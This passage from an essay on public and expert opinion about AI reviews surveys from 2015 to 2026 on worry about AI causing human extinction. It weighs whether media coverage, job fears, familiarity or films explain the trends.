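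The two groups differ widely on what AI will do for the country and for jobs, but hold similar views on false information, bias and regulation. These are mostly everyday effects, so the comparison is little evidence of how the groups' views on extinction compare.

Pew did not weight the experts' answers, because nobody knows the make-up of the whole group. Among the experts, 63 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure of 56 per cent implies that about three-quarters of them were men. An equal split would have lowered it to about 50 per cent, which would still leave a very large gap with the public.

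In a second comparison, *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) defined experts differently, as corresponding authors at American institutions whose AI papers were published between 2010 and 2020 and listed in the Web of Science database. In March and April 2022, 2,352 of them responded, a rate of 8 per cent. Only about half worked in computer and information science, and 19 per cent were in medical sciences. Many probably apply machine learning to problems in their own field.

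Bao asked how likely AI was to bring benefits such as better health or a stronger economy, and harms such as lost jobs or threats to personal liberty. Bao then used a statistical method to group respondents with similar patterns of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues report that in the version Bao, Calice and Brossard published in 2025, 40.9 per cent of the scientists expected both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2 per cent of the public. Another 20.6 per cent of the scientists were simply positive, compared with 4.4 per cent of the public.

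The sizes of the other classes are less reliable. In Bao's dissertation, which used the same survey, 21 per cent of scientists were sceptical, meaning they expected high risks and few benefits, compared with 9.5 per cent in the published article. The share expecting both high risks and high benefits was about 41 per cent in each.

On a seven-point scale, scientists and the public gave almost the same average ratings to the chance that AI would threaten liberties (4.6 for both) or displace workers (5.0 and 5.1). Scientists gave higher ratings than the public to the chance that it would improve people's health (5.3 and 4.0) or strengthen the economy (5.2 and 3.7). In Britain, the London survey similarly found agreement on harms and a wide gap on benefits. The public ratings come from *Whose AI?*, by Bao, Krause and colleagues, which surveyed 2,700 people in 2020, two years before the scientists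 were surveyed. Both surveys ended before ChatGPT was released.

Experts are calmer than the public overall, but mainly because they expect more good from AI. The common picture of a frightened public and calm experts is therefore only half right. Bao's list of harms did not include extinction.

### Polls from 2015 to 2026

Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare, but two pollsters have each repeated a question about the end of humanity. Monmouth University asked in 2015 and again in 2023 whether people were worried that intelligent machines could one day put the human race's existence at risk (Monmouth University, 2023). YouGov asks how concerned people are that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It first polled 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, days after the pause letter (YouGov, 2023), and has since used much smaller samples. MarketingProfs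 reported the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) reports those for March and June 2025.

| Date | Pollster | At least somewhat worried | Prominent warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Monmouth University | 44% | First open letter, that January |
| January 2023 | Monmouth University | 55% | None yet that year; ChatGPT was two months old |
| April 2023 | YouGov | 46% | Pause letter, days earlier |
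| November 2023 | YouGov | 43% | Hinton's departure and the extinction statement, in May |
| November–December 2024 | YouGov | 36% | None on the scale of 2023 |
| March 2025 | YouGov | 37% | None on the scale of 2023 |
| June 2025 | YouGov | 43% | Four months before the call for a ban on superintelligence |

Monmouth's figures should not be combined with YouGov's, because Monmouth interviewed people by phone and asked about a risk "one day", which is easier to agree with. The 6-point rise between March and June 2025 is also close to the margin of error. If each poll has a margin of 4 points, the difference between them has a margin of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points.

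YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45 to 44. This reverses an earlier pattern. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, 70 per cent of Donald Trump's voters saw a threat to humanity, compared with 60 per cent of Joe Biden's, according to Business Insider. The new pattern had appeared before the resignations and warnings of September 2026. When YouGov asked that March about "a technology" ending the human race, 46 per cent of Democrats were worried, compared with 37 per cent of Republicans.

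Other polls show how much the results depend on wording. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of registered voters surveyed around the start of June thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. Less than four months later, Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Some of that gap may be real change, but most of it is probably because people can be concerned that something could happen without thinking it likely.

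People also agree with statements that are hard to reconcile. In October 2025, YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo. SmarterArticles reports that 63 per cent thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control. In the same poll, according to Android Central (2025), 61 per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least 24 per cent must have called both likely. Both could be true, since a system no smarter than humans can still get out of control, but the overlap suggests that many people were giving quick reactions rather than settled forecasts.

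Fear of extinction doesn't seem to have much effect on how people vote, either. Only 6 per cent of Jain's respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI. The surveys of machine-learning researchers showed a similar pattern.

### Did the coverage create the fear?

Some of the fear is older than the coverage. Monmouth University cites a 1987 poll in which 39 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good. In January 2023 the figure was 41 per cent, according to AI Impacts. The share expecting more good than harm changed more over the same period, falling from 20 to 9 per cent. Existential worry rose from 44 to 55 per cent between two Monmouth polls eight years apart, also before the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the statement on extinction. Warnings from Musk and Stephen Hawking, which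 made headlines for years, may have contributed to that increase, as may ChatGPT, which 60 per cent of respondents had heard of, but two polls are not enough to separate these causes.

After that, opinion did not follow the news closely. YouGov's figure fell from 46 per cent in April 2023 to 36 per cent at the end of 2024, despite the warnings of 2023 and the surge in coverage. If alarming coverage steadily built up fear, the figure should have risen. The fall would fit a short-lived effect, in which the pause letter raised concern for only a few weeks. Nobody can check this, because there is no YouGov result with the same wording from just before the letter.

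Two Quinnipiac polls provide another partial test. In March 2026, and again in September after the new warnings, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The answers hardly changed, with 53 per cent expecting more harm in September. Answers to the question about human survival were the most likely to have changed, but Quinnipiac gave no earlier figure for it.

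Comparing people with different news habits is not a reliable way to measure the effects of coverage. Bao, Krause and colleagues found that Americans who paid much more attention to political news than to science news were more sceptical of AI. But people choose their news, and those who already distrust technology may prefer politics. Walter and colleagues found that media habits predicted opinions of AI scientists much less well than opinions of climate scientists. This is weak evidence against a large media effect, because a message that reached everyone equally would not produce differences between audiences.

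Worry about jobs, the obvious rival explanation, doesn't fit the rise of 2025. While YouGov's figure for extinction went from 37 to 43 per cent, the share of workers worried about losing their job or hours stayed at about 35 per cent, where it had been since 2023. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48 per cent in August 2024 to 31 per cent in June 2025. Jobs may have mattered more since then. Quinnipiac University found that the share of adults expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, also report growing worry about job losses, alongside rising concern about AI in general.

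Greater familiarity with AI was associated with more concern in one poll and more hope in another. In the late 2024 poll that MarketingProfs reported, 49 per cent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it ending humanity, compared with 36 per cent of all respondents. In June 2025, YouGov found that weekly users were much more hopeful than the public about AI's effect on society, with 51 per cent expecting a positive effect and 27 per cent a negative one. These results are compatible if people who know AI well expect both more good and more harm from it, as many of Bao's scientists did. But frequent users and people who know a lot about AI may differ from others in many ways, including age and occupation, so neither result shows that experience of AI changed their minds.

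Films are the hardest cause to test because almost everyone has grown up with stories about murderous machines. They could help explain why so many people were uneasy in 1987, but not why concern fell after 2023 and then rose again. Distrust of AI companies, rather than fear of extinction, could explain much of the support for regulation. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In the same poll, 52 per cent were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own.
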